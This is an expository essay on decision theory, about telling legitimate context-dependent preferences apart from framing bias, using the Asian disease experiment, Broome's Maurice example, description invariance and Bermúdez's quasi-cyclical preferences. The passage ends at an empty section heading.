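# Telling legitimate context-dependence from framing bias

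## What is the difference between a preference that depends on context and a framing bias?

A person's preference depends on context when they choose or value an option differently in a new context, although the option itself, as first described, has not changed. Very often the new context gives them a good reason to do so, and then the context-dependence is legitimate. A framing effect is a narrower case in which people choose differently when the same facts are described differently. It is a framing bias if the change of description gives them no good reason to choose differently. Both definitions depend on what counts as a good reason, and decision theorists, psychologists and economists have offered several competing accounts of this.

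### An umbrella and an epidemic

A woman wants an umbrella when it rains and leaves the same umbrella at home when the sky is clear. Nobody would call this change in preference a mistake, and if asked, she would give the weather as her reason.

The other case is the best-known experiment on framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and a second group of 155 read them described as deaths.

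| Version | Sure programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 22% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both rows describe the same sure programme and the same gamble. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 percent) would have switched from the sure programme to the gamble because the wording changed.

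Neither choice is wrong on its own. Some people dislike gambling with lives, and others would rather take the chance of saving everyone. The political scientist Gaines (2025) writes in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." Switching between the choices looks like an error because the person who switches has no change in circumstances to cite, whereas the umbrella carrier can cite the rain. Gaines also repeats Kahneman's story that Tversky gave the problem to public-health officials, who were swayed by the framing like everyone else and responded with "embarrassed silence" when they were told.

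Tversky and Kahneman compared the switch in preference to an effect of visual perspective. If one of two neighbouring peaks looks taller at first, but the other looks taller as a hiker walks on, she will conclude that one of her impressions is false, even if she never learns the true heights. They limited the comparison because preferences have no equivalent of a true height that anyone could measure. They also did not think that reversals are "necessarily irrational", since looking for every other way to describe a problem may not be worth the effort.

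### The vocabulary of choice

Decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs and desires should fit together when she chooses, has terms for stating what went wrong in the second case. A preference is a comparative attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more worthy of choice. A choice is what the person then does, and it may not match her preference. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, by the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, Romeo could have eloped with Juliet but takes poison because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping.

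An outcome is what finally happens to a person. In modern theory, its utility is only a number that marks its place in her ranking of outcomes, not a quantity of pleasure. A ranking alone does not show how far apart two outcomes are, so theorists measure the distances with gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok for certain as with a lottery that gives her a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

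An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the umbrella example, suppose the owner values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with the umbrella at 7 in any weather, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 10 percent, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 9, which is more than 7, so she leaves it at home. At 80 percent, going without has an expected utility of only 2, so she takes it. She switches at 30 percent. Her choice changes because her belief about the weather changes, while her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same.

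The theory also constrains preferences. Under transitivity, a person who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries should prefer cherries to strawberries. If she instead preferred strawberries to cherries, a trader could charge her a small fee for each of a series of swaps that left her with the fruit she started with and less money. Under independence, which concerns gambles, someone who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam should prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Amsterdam and staying at home, because the chance of staying at home is the same in both and should not affect the comparison. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who obeys these two rules, can rank any two options and meets a technical condition called continuity chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

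Description invariance, the principle that a thing should have the same value however it is described, is so obvious that theorists often don't list it among their assumptions. Economists tend to make a broader assumption without stating it, that preferences do not vary with "context or framing". Hausman thinks independence from context is scarcely tenable even as an idealization. He has no general preference between coffee and beer, but he wants coffee at seven in the morning with his cereal and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. The usual solution is to include the time, the heat and the lawn in the description of each option, so that his preferences no longer change. This solution needs some limit, though, because one could include the words "saved" and "die" in the outcomes of the disease problem in the same way.

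Without that manoeuvre, choosing the sure programme in the first version of the disease problem and the gamble in the second contradicts the theory. The first choice implies that u(200) is greater than 1/3 × u(600) + 2/3 × u(0), where u(n) is the utility of n survivors, and the second implies that it is smaller. Many utility functions fit either choice alone, as the psychologist Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, but none fits both.

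Tversky and Kahneman had an explanation ready in prospect theory, their model of how people in fact decide. On this model people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life makes less of an impression than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, and "die" sets it at nobody dead. With the curvature that they estimated in 1992, saving 200 people feels about 38 percent as good as saving 600, which beats a one-in-three chance. Losing 400 feels about 70 percent as bad as losing 600, which is worse than a two-in-three chance. (This leaves aside the model's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.)

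### How large the effect is

Later studies have mostly replicated the effect, but at a smaller size. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar tasks, in which 63 percent of participants chose the sure gain and 41 percent chose the sure loss. That gap is 22 points, compared with 50 in the original study. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 samples in 2014 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise a success rate from 36 to 64 percent.

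In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of 0.69. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which comes from the same survey, 66 percent chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 37 percent chose it when they were described as deaths. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, respondents marked their preference on a six-point scale, and the wording about deaths moved the average almost a full point towards the gamble. A later wave of the same project gave nearly the same result.

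One replication, by Gaines, failed. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans how their own state should loosen its COVID rules, and found a gap of only about 5 points between the two versions. Most of the other replications from that year found an effect at least as large as the Many Labs one, so his wording may partly explain his result. His first version offered to "save 200 of those 600 people", which makes the 400 deaths easy to infer. In an earlier experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, the effect disappeared when the description of the sure programme gave both numbers, 200 saved and 400 dead. Gaines observes, however, that the answers to his deaths version, which he had changed less, differed most from the 1981 figures. David Mandel has argued that the whole effect is a linguistic artifact, but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, found that it survived more precise wording.

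So the switch is real and common, and a good many people do not make it.

### Other kinds of context

Wording is only one of the things that can change while an option stays put, and the other kinds raise the same question.

- The menu may change. Someone who picks the cheaper of two cameras may pick the dearer one once the shop adds a third.
- The procedure may change. An employer can set a salary for one applicant alone or for two side by side, and a form can arrive with a box already ticked.
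- Mood matters, whether the decision itself brings it on or the person carries it over from something else. It can also alter the pull of other contexts: Rachev and colleagues found a slightly larger framing effect among people who reported more stress.
- So does the state of a person's body or life. Money may be worth more, or less, to someone who has fallen ill.
- The reference point may shift. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the races and is considering $10 on a long shot at 15 to 1. He can see the bet as a chance to win $140 or as a chance to go home even, and their theory predicts that he will be keener on it in the second case.
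- Attention is limited, so a person in a hurry may decide on whichever feature she happens to notice first.

Some of these look more like the rain, a legitimate reason for a preference to change, and some look more like the word "die", a source of framing bias. People who have thought hard about several of them disagree on which kind they are.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who uses choices as evidence of what people want can make two mistakes. The first is to treat an effect of the question's wording as a value people hold. Suppose a health ministry puts the lives-saved version to the public, sees 72 percent choose the certain option, and bases its epidemic plan on the public's dislike of risk. If the ministry had worded the question in terms of deaths, it would have found that most people chose the gamble.

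The opposite mistake is to treat a value as an artifact. An adviser who noticed that Hausman wants coffee on some occasions and beer on others might conclude that his tastes are unstable and always serve him whichever he orders more often. The mistake is less obvious when the amount of risk a patient will accept changes after a diagnosis, because an outsider can easily mistake a change in what matters to her for a lapse of judgment. Guarding against one mistake also tends to make the other more likely, since any rule that removes every effect of context will remove some reasons too.

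Spotting an artifact does not settle what to do about it, either. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73 percent of respondents made a pair of separate choices that together gave them a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760. Only 3 percent chose a different pair, which offered the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750. When the researchers combined each pair into a single gamble and showed the two gambles side by side, all 86 people in a new group chose the better one. The right correction is clear in this problem but not in the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that people would like their preferences not to depend on the frame, but often cannot tell which of the two conflicting preferences to give up.

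### When inconsistency is evidence of irrationality

Concluding that someone chose badly because she chose differently in two contexts requires two assumptions, which experimenters often leave unstated and untested. One is that she has the same information in both contexts. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the sky is dark has different information on dark and clear days, so her inconsistency is harmless. Equivalent wordings can also lead a reader to different conclusions about the situation, and some psychologists explain framing effects this way. Experimenters assume that their two wordings give the reader the same information because they wrote them to be equivalent.

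The other assumption is that the person has a complete ranking, meaning that for any two options, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is doubtful for hard comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people in the world learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If she has no ranking of these options, picking one today and the other tomorrow does not show that either pick was a mistake.

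A complete ranking can still contain ties. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) cautions against reading too much into the famous percentages from the disease problem, because the two programmes may be tied for some people. Both save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about that average loses nothing by choosing either one under either wording. The experiment did not measure how much anyone else would lose. Even if many people are indifferent, it is odd that changing the wording shifts so many of their choices in the same direction.

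## When do two outcomes count as different?

The most influential answer is that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher John Broome proposed this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to limit re-individuation, which splits one outcome into several by adding features to it, such as the hour or the heat. Re-individuation made Hausman's tastes for coffee and beer consistent, but without a limit it would make anyone's preferences consistent, even those of someone who switches programmes in the disease problem.

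### Maurice

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. Between home and Rome he picks home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between mountaineering and home, however, he picks mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Going to Rome instead of up a mountain strikes him as cultured, not cowardly.)

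If A ≻ B means that he prefers A to B, his preferences are:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Transitivity requires anyone who has the first two of these preferences to prefer home to mountaineering, but Maurice prefers mountaineering. Yet he can give a sensible reason for each choice. Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that such cases are easy to construct. They need only a consideration, like cowardice, that matters when a person compares one pair of options but not another.

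The repair is to split "home" in two. Staying at home when the alternative was Rome is "home, not a coward", and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering is "home, a coward". Now the preferences run:

home, not a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, a coward

No outcome appears twice, so Maurice's preferences no longer form a cycle. Transitivity still requires, for example, that he prefer being at home without cowardice to being at home with it, and he does. The economist Amartya Sen's dinner guest, who takes the smaller of two apples out of politeness, can use the same defence.

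Splitting the outcomes does not stop Maurice from losing money, though. Suppose he holds a place on a climbing trip. He pays a trader a small fee to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and another to exchange Rome for staying at home. Then the trader offers him the climb again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. Broome thinks this is no evidence that Maurice is irrational, because the trader has turned staying at home into a worse outcome by renewing the offer, much as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader tricks nobody, since he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Broome may well be right about Maurice, but if people with transitive preferences can lose money in this way too, then one of decision theorists' favourite arguments for transitivity, the threat of losing money, is a poor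 one.

### The emptiness problem

Filipović's other character, Herb, is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. He also hates the idea of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat.

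This looks like a plain case of going round in circles. But Herb can split "Fiat" as Maurice split "home":

Fiat (instead of Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (instead of Volkswagen)

His preferences are now transitive as well. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle in the same way, by distinguishing "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C". Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because an axiom that every possible set of preferences satisfies rules nothing out.

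Transitivity connects two preferences through an outcome they share, as Rome connects Maurice's first two. Suppose a person distinguishes every option by what she would be turning down. Three options become six outcomes, and she can face only three choices between them: A-instead-of-B against B-instead-of-A, and likewise for the other two pairs. Each outcome occurs in exactly one choice. Ten options give 90 outcomes and 45 choices, and still no two choices share an outcome. Her choices therefore cannot reveal a cycle, whatever she picks, and Johanna Thoma's survey *Decision Theory* also describes this consequence.

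The independence axiom is also at risk. Theorists have used the same device to defend choices that seem to violate it, for instance by counting regret as part of the outcome of a losing ticket.

### Justifiers

Broome's remedy has two versions. In the first, theorists should treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference "makes it rational to have a preference between them". He calls such a difference a justifier. The second version lets people split outcomes as finely as they like, but adds rational requirements of indifference, which require a rational person to be indifferent between two outcomes that do not differ by a justifier.

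The two versions lead to the same verdict. Suppose the mere presence of Volkswagen among the alternatives is not a justifier. Under the rule about splitting, Herb has only one outcome called "Fiat", and his preferences form a cycle. Under the requirement of indifference, he may count two Fiat outcomes but must value them equally. His chain of preferences ranks one above the other, so he is irrational either way. For Broome, a difference between outcomes is a justifier if it makes one better or worse than the other. Maurice therefore has a justifier if staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, because that makes it worse than staying at home when the alternative is Rome.

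Many decision theorists are reluctant to accept this remedy because it conflicts with a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, such as intransitive preferences, or wanting an end while rejecting the best means to it. Most decision theorists are moderate Humeans in practice, and the position appeals to them because they can criticise someone's choices without telling her what to want.

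A requirement of indifference limits what a person may rationally want. If Herb must be indifferent between the two Fiats, then preferring one is irrational whatever else he prefers, and no Humean can agree to this. But if a moderate Humean rejects all such requirements, she cannot stop outcomes from being split ever more finely, and her consistency axioms no longer constrain any choice a person could actually face. Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

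### Feeling silly and hating Fiats

The difficulty for Broome is to say which differences are justifiers. Cowardice is a fairly easy case. Filipović offers a harder one, in which Maurice has the same preferences but a new reason for choosing mountaineering over home. If he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down mountaineering. On Broome's account, feeling silly is a justifier if it changes how good the evening at home is. But Filipović thinks that nobody can settle whether it does without first settling whether Maurice may reasonably distinguish the two evenings, which was the original question.

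If Maurice's feeling of silliness makes two outcomes different, then Herb's hatred of Fiats seems to do so too, because it is also an unpleasant feeling that a particular alternative causes. Broome would then need a list of permitted feelings that includes silliness but excludes hatred of Fiats. If Maurice's feeling doesn't make the outcomes different, he can ask why he should obey a rule that makes him treat two evenings as equally good when one is plainly worse for him.

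Broome has a partial reply, since elsewhere he declines to count an outcome as two different ones when a comparison only brings a new consideration to mind and leaves the outcome as good as it was. Maurice's evening is worse if he spends it feeling foolish, whereas Herb's flash of dislike while reading a list of shares is over once he has bought them. This test would settle many cases, but it depends on how long a feeling lasts, not on whether the feeling makes sense. If Herb would resent his Fiat shares for years, owning them would be worse for him, and someone would still have to decide whether he should avoid the resentment or get over it.

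A moderate Humean can criticise Herb without any list of feelings, so Herb is not an ideal test case. His only objective is a higher return, and Fiat shares earn the same return whatever he turned down to buy them, so he is choosing bad means to his own end. Filipović also describes a Herb who expects Italian carmakers' shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This Herb's mistake is a silly belief, and Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgment. But a Humean has no grounds for criticising a collector who has no interest in returns and no false beliefs, and simply hates owning a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen.

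### Looking for a limit in the person's own attitudes

Other philosophers have tried to limit the splitting without deciding which preferences are reasonable. Philip Pettit proposed in 1991 that two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in some quality that the person cares about. He added that caring about a quality must involve more than having certain preferences between outcomes. Herb therefore cannot use his cycle as proof that he cares which shares he turned down.

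Pettit starts with qualities because a single prospect can attract and repel for different reasons. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the example of John, who wants to go to the cinema but knows this would disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. Pettit concludes that decision theorists must rely on everyday psychology to learn which qualities matter to people. Mamou finds that conclusion unsupported. Even if it is right, the rule excludes only people who invent a concern after the fact, so it does not exclude the collector who sincerely hates his Fiat.

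James Dreier proposed in 1996 that theorists should also look at preferences between things that nobody could be offered together. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home, not a coward", since staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative, but he can imagine the choice. He prefers "home, not a coward" to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he ought to prefer staying at home to mountaineering if the cowardice could be taken away. If he does, his preferences are transitive, but if he would still rather climb, cowardice was not the explanation and he is irrational. The same goes for a Maurice who had never noticed the cycle, or who noticed it and did not care about what he was turning down.

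So a person can fail Dreier's test, which would be impossible if outcomes could be split without restriction. Mamou argues that the test still gives wrong answers. His character Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice but different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick, so between those two she stays at home. Dreier's test seems to require that she prefer staying at home to the mountains under some description. She would not, even though her preferences make sense.

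This objection is weaker than it looks. Mauricette's explanation is about Rome, so Rome is the outcome to split. From best to worst, she then ranks Rome without homesickness, the mountains, home, and Rome with homesickness. This requires only that she prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, which she presumably does. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and complains that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational. The complaint is fair as a point about convenience, but a person who can say what bothers her has a good idea of which comparisons to check.

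Filipović's objection to Dreier is harder to answer. Asked to imagine choosing between Fiat-instead-of-Renault and Volkswagen, Herb may well say he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault, because he hates Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. He would then pass Dreier's test. Anyone with cyclic preferences can pass by having suitable preferences about imaginary choices like this one, and nothing in the test explains why having them makes the original cycle reasonable. Someone whose real reason is bad can therefore still pass, even though the test can catch people who misstate their reasons.

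### Handing the question to another theory

Mamou himself argues that the emptiness problem is not a problem for decision theory. Theorists analysing a choice assume that their description of it includes everything that matters to the person choosing. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for instance, they list only the sums of money, which assumes that the bettor does not care about the colour for its own sake. If she does, they should add the colour to the description before they start. Maurice may say that three outcomes capture everything he cares about, in which case he is irrational, or that it takes four, in which case he is not, but he cannot say both. Decision theorists can report both results, but Mamou thinks they should not choose between the descriptions. He wants a separate theory of representation to do that.

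He has a good reason for keeping the two jobs apart. If the same theory covered both, a person who chose badly could always blame the description, and nobody could tell a bad decision from a bad account of what the decision was about. He applies this to the disease problem, where calling people inconsistent assumes that "be saved" and "not die" describe the same thing for them, and the axioms cannot establish that.

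It might seem that a more flexible version of decision theory could avoid the question. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities, and the total does not depend on how finely one divides it. For Maurice:

value of home = value of home without cowardice × P(no cowardice, given home) + value of home with cowardice × P(cowardice, given home)

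Suppose home is worth 10 to Maurice without cowardice and 2 with it, while Rome is worth 8 and mountaineering 5. If he thinks cowardice is as likely as not, home is worth 6. But when he actually chooses, he knows what the alternative is. The probability of cowardice is 0 when the alternative is Rome, so home is worth 10 and beats Rome's 8. It is 1 when the alternative is mountaineering, so home is worth 2 and loses to mountaineering's 5. The formula fits Maurice's choices, and it would fit Herb's equally well if his two Fiats replaced the two homes. Mamou likewise concludes that Jeffrey's theory does not settle whether Maurice is rational.

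Mamou's answer moves the problem without solving it. Herb cares a great deal about what he turned down, so a complete description of what matters to him includes it, and under that description he is consistent. If the theory of representation excludes it, that theory plays the role Broome intended for justifiers, and a Humean will object to it for the same reason. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeans may still succeed at this earlier stage.

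Some theorists accept that a suitable description can make anyone consistent. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Francesco Guala, expected utility theory is a way of organising what is known about a person's beliefs and desires, rather than a standard she can fail to meet. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's framework at least makes the disputed features explicit. It sorts what a person responds to into properties of the option itself, of the option in relation to its context, and of the context alone, so that theorists can state which properties they accept as reasons. But the sorting does not settle which ones they should accept, because Maurice's cowardice and Herb's dislike of turning down Volkswagen are both relational.

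### Giving up transitivity in some domains

Filipović thinks all of these attempts fail for one of two reasons. If a person's own interests determine which outcomes count as different, those interests both define and rank her outcomes, and she will almost never turn out to be irrational. If something outside her interests determines this, theorists need an account of which concerns are good ones, and rationality is no longer a matter of consistency alone. Such an account will also vary between cultures, since what counts as cowardly is partly cultural. Two people with the same preferences and reasoning could then differ in rationality because they live in different societies.

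Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes according to what else was on offer. An outcome would simply be something that a person can choose, exchange and end up with. Its history can still matter, so $100 stolen differs from $100 received as a gift, but staying at home is the same outcome whatever the alternatives were. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović accepts that they are also rational. Transitivity becomes a requirement only in some domains, and in others people can use whatever method of choosing works well in their surroundings. Maurice might take the first option that he finds acceptable, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested people often should, and then no trader can lead him through a cycle of trades. Filipović adds that a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) of more than 100 studies of inconsistent choice found no evidence that traders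 exploit people in this way.

The proposal fits Maurice well and spares theorists some contorted descriptions, but it has drawbacks that Filipović does not dwell on. If Maurice takes the first acceptable option, where he goes depends on which invitation arrives first, and this new context effect needs a justification. Filipović also calls his proposal a brief draft and leaves for later work the question of where each method of choosing is adequate. Presumably Herb's preferences should be transitive when he buys shares, but Maurice's need not be when he plans a trip. The natural explanation is that what Herb turned down doesn't affect his returns, while cowardice matters to how Maurice wants to live. But that is a judgment about which reasons are good, and a theorist who has made it could have used it to say which outcomes to split.

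A consistency test therefore cannot by itself tell bias from reason. An economist who finds a cycle in a man's choices knows that he either responded to a difference she left out or made a mistake. She can always remove the cycle by adding a difference to her description of the outcomes, so removing it is no evidence that the difference was a good reason for his choices. She has to find out what he was responding to and decide whether it is worth caring about. Maurice will mention cowardice, which most people will understand as a reason. Someone who switched programmes in the disease problem could only say that he had read "saved" the first time and "die" the second, and the axioms cannot show whether that is a reason.

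## Can it be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions?

It can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions if the person does not know that they describe the same outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether it can still be rational once she knows, and the answer may depend on whether her values rank the options at all. Under description invariance, the principle that preferences should not change with how an outcome is described, a man is irrational if his only reason for choosing differently is that one description uses the word "saved" and the other uses "die". Taken literally, the principle also makes people irrational when they have made no error of reasoning, so it needs exceptions.

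### What the person knows

The philosopher Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, works out the exceptions to the principle through a series of cases. The principle has no exceptions for the first agent, who is perfectly rational and knows everything. This agent cannot admire Cicero's oratory more than Tully's, because she knows that both names belong to the same Roman. She also knows everything else about him, so she learns nothing from a speaker's choice of name.

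A history student greatly admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline and is unimpressed by Tully's legal defences, because he does not realise that Cicero and Tully are the same man. When he rates Cicero above Tully, he is ignorant but not incoherent. Fisher therefore considers an exception for anyone who does not know that two descriptions refer to the same thing.

That exception is too generous. A customer in a clothes shop tries on several dresses, and an assistant asks her how well each one fitted. The last dress is yellow, and she does not know that Givenchy made it. Suppose she would rate its fit higher if the assistant called it "the Givenchy one" than if he called it "the yellow one". Like the student, she does not know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing. But she has just worn the dress, and knowing the brand would add nothing to what she knows about its fit, so the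 higher rating is snobbery. Fisher therefore narrows the exception. Ignorance excuses a person only if she thinks the descriptions might refer to different things whose differences would justify different valuations. The student believes there are two orators, one better than the other, but the customer has no comparable belief about fit.

Fisher also considers a basketball player who made 40 percent of his shots and so missed 60 percent. People rate him higher when they read about the shots he made. Some of them may read both figures as minimums, taking "made 40 percent" to mean at least 40 percent and "missed 60 percent" to mean at least 60 percent. The higher rating is then reasonable, because only the first description allows that he is better than a 40 percent shooter. Fisher concludes that the descriptions must share an object as the person understood them at the time, and she doubts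 that a later reading, made with both versions in view, should overrule the earlier one. She accepts that "at least" readings cannot explain every framing effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues add that such readings are implausible when the options are gambles for money (*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, 2025).

The word "made" may also suggest that 40 percent is good compared with other players, since speakers tend to choose their words with such comparisons in mind. The player's standing among others could be part of his performance or only part of its surroundings. Someone who splits outcomes finely, as Maurice did, would call it part of the performance. Fisher leaves the question open and adds an exception for surroundings so that her principle works either way.

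Her final principle is that a rational person values a thing the same way under two descriptions, with one exception. The valuations may differ if, for all the person knows, the descriptions refer to different things, or to the same thing in different surroundings, and that difference would justify a different valuation.

Fisher concludes that experimenters should rule out that people understood the two versions differently before calling a framing effect irrational. This is a fair demand that many experiments do not meet. But the condition that a difference must justify a different valuation is the same as Broome's justifier condition, and Fisher does not say which differences qualify. She uses clear-cut examples and grants that intuitions about others may vary. She also grants that the principle may need more work to handle people who don't see everything that follows from their beliefs.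 For example, a reader of the disease problem may never subtract 200 from 600, and it is not obvious whether she is irrational or just inattentive.

### Agamemnon's preferences

None of these exceptions covers a person who knows that both descriptions fit one act in one set of surroundings. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that even she can sometimes be rational. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the commander of a Greek fleet that has no wind to carry it to Troy. A prophet tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez's case has four steps:

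1. Agamemnon can kill Iphigenia or refuse, and if he refuses he fails his ships and people.
2. When he thinks of the killing as following Artemis's will, he prefers it to failing his ships and people.
3. When he thinks of it as murdering his daughter, he prefers failing his ships and people.
4. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

His preferences therefore run:

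following Artemis's will ≻ failing his ships and people ≻ murdering his daughter

Bermúdez calls preferences like these quasi-cyclical. They would form a cycle if the first and last items were treated as the same outcome, and Agamemnon knows that they are the same. He cannot avoid the cycle as Maurice did, by treating an outcome as different depending on the alternative, because killing Iphigenia is both obedience and murder, and the alternative is the same in both comparisons.

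According to Bermúdez, people choose between outcomes as they see them, never between bare outcomes, and their preferences attach to these framed outcomes. They also have reasons for their preferences, and some reasons are hard to feel from the wrong point of view. A commander thinking about his fleet may barely register what he owes his daughter. To do justice to a decision that affects both, he must take up both points of view, and each gives him a preference. Bermúdez thinks that if this is the rational way to approach a complicated situation, the resulting preferences are rational too.

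Bermúdez does not extend this to every inconsistency. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, quotes his requirement that the frames not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. The prophecy meets this requirement because Agamemnon's whole community accepts it. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but does not use it to explain simple choices between risks, like the disease problem.

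### Does Agamemnon really have both preferences?

Most of Bermúdez's critics agree that Agamemnon is torn, but deny that he has contradictory preferences about a single act. *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (Weisel and Zultan, 2022) argues that Bermúdez has confused preferences about an outcome with preferences about aspects of it. Suppose obeying Artemis and saving the expedition is worth 8 to Agamemnon and his daughter's life is worth 10. He would sacrifice her if he considered only the first aspect and refuse if he considered only the second. The act has both aspects, so he subtracts one number from the other and refuses. A car buyer who likes a car's speed but dislikes its price makes a similar trade-off without having contradictory preferences about the car. Weisel and Zultan allow that a frame can still affect behaviour by changing how someone perceives an aspect. Their account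 handles ordinary trade-offs well, but Agamemnon can do the subtraction only if he has some rate of exchange between his daughter and his fleet.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, thinks that the two preferences hold only other things being equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, other things being equal, and still decide on the sacrifice because here they are not equal. Both statements about him can therefore be true without contradiction, but this does not explain how he gets from them to a decision. Lau simply supposes that taking everything into account will produce one.

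Lau also describes a way for frames to matter without violating description invariance. Some projects succeed only if a person approaches them in the right frame of mind, for instance believing that intelligence can grow with effort. She is then choosing the project and the frame of mind together, and because different frames of mind lead to different results, the options really are different. This may be true of a hard university course, but it is not true of Agamemnon's choice, because his daughter dies however he thinks about it.

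Another objection, which Dohrn attributes to Francesco Guala among others, concerns the word "preference". On the usual view in decision theory, a person has a preference only after weighing all the reasons. Before that she has wishes and desires, which can conflict without irrationality. In Bermúdez's other example, Macbeth wishes to be king even if it means murder, and also wishes not to murder the king. He then kills the king, and Dohrn asks what evidence there is that he still preferred not to. Bermúdez points to Macbeth's remorse, but remorse could equally come from a wish that he overrode, or from a preference that changed after the murder. Dohrn concedes that the two sides could end up merely using "preference" differently, but he defends the usual meaning, arguing that decision theorists need a word for whatever guides deliberate action.

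Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, challenges the fourth step. Fisher argues that Agamemnon must be able to think of the act neutrally to know that obeying Artemis and murdering Iphigenia are the same act. He is therefore not confined to framed outcomes, and can ask himself whether he prefers the act to the alternative, all things considered. This seems right about what he can think, but being able to ask the question does not guarantee that he will have an answer.

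According to Dohrn, Bermúdez responds that people cannot always turn their reasons into a neutral preference. The force of some reasons depends on the frame in which they appear, and those reasons influence a person less when she steps back from the frame. If she cannot consider all her reasons together, she may have more than one ranking, each as complete a verdict as she can reach. Bermúdez also rejects the idea that preferences are mainly a matter of what people do.

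The response has some merit, since a father who thinks of his daughter's death only as "the act" has probably left out something important. But Dohrn points out that Bermúdez does not make clear whether the response is about psychology or rationality. If certain reasons lose their force when a person steps back, her neutral preference may neglect them, but it does not follow that she has two framed preferences instead, let alone that she ought to.

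### Acting on quasi-cyclical preferences

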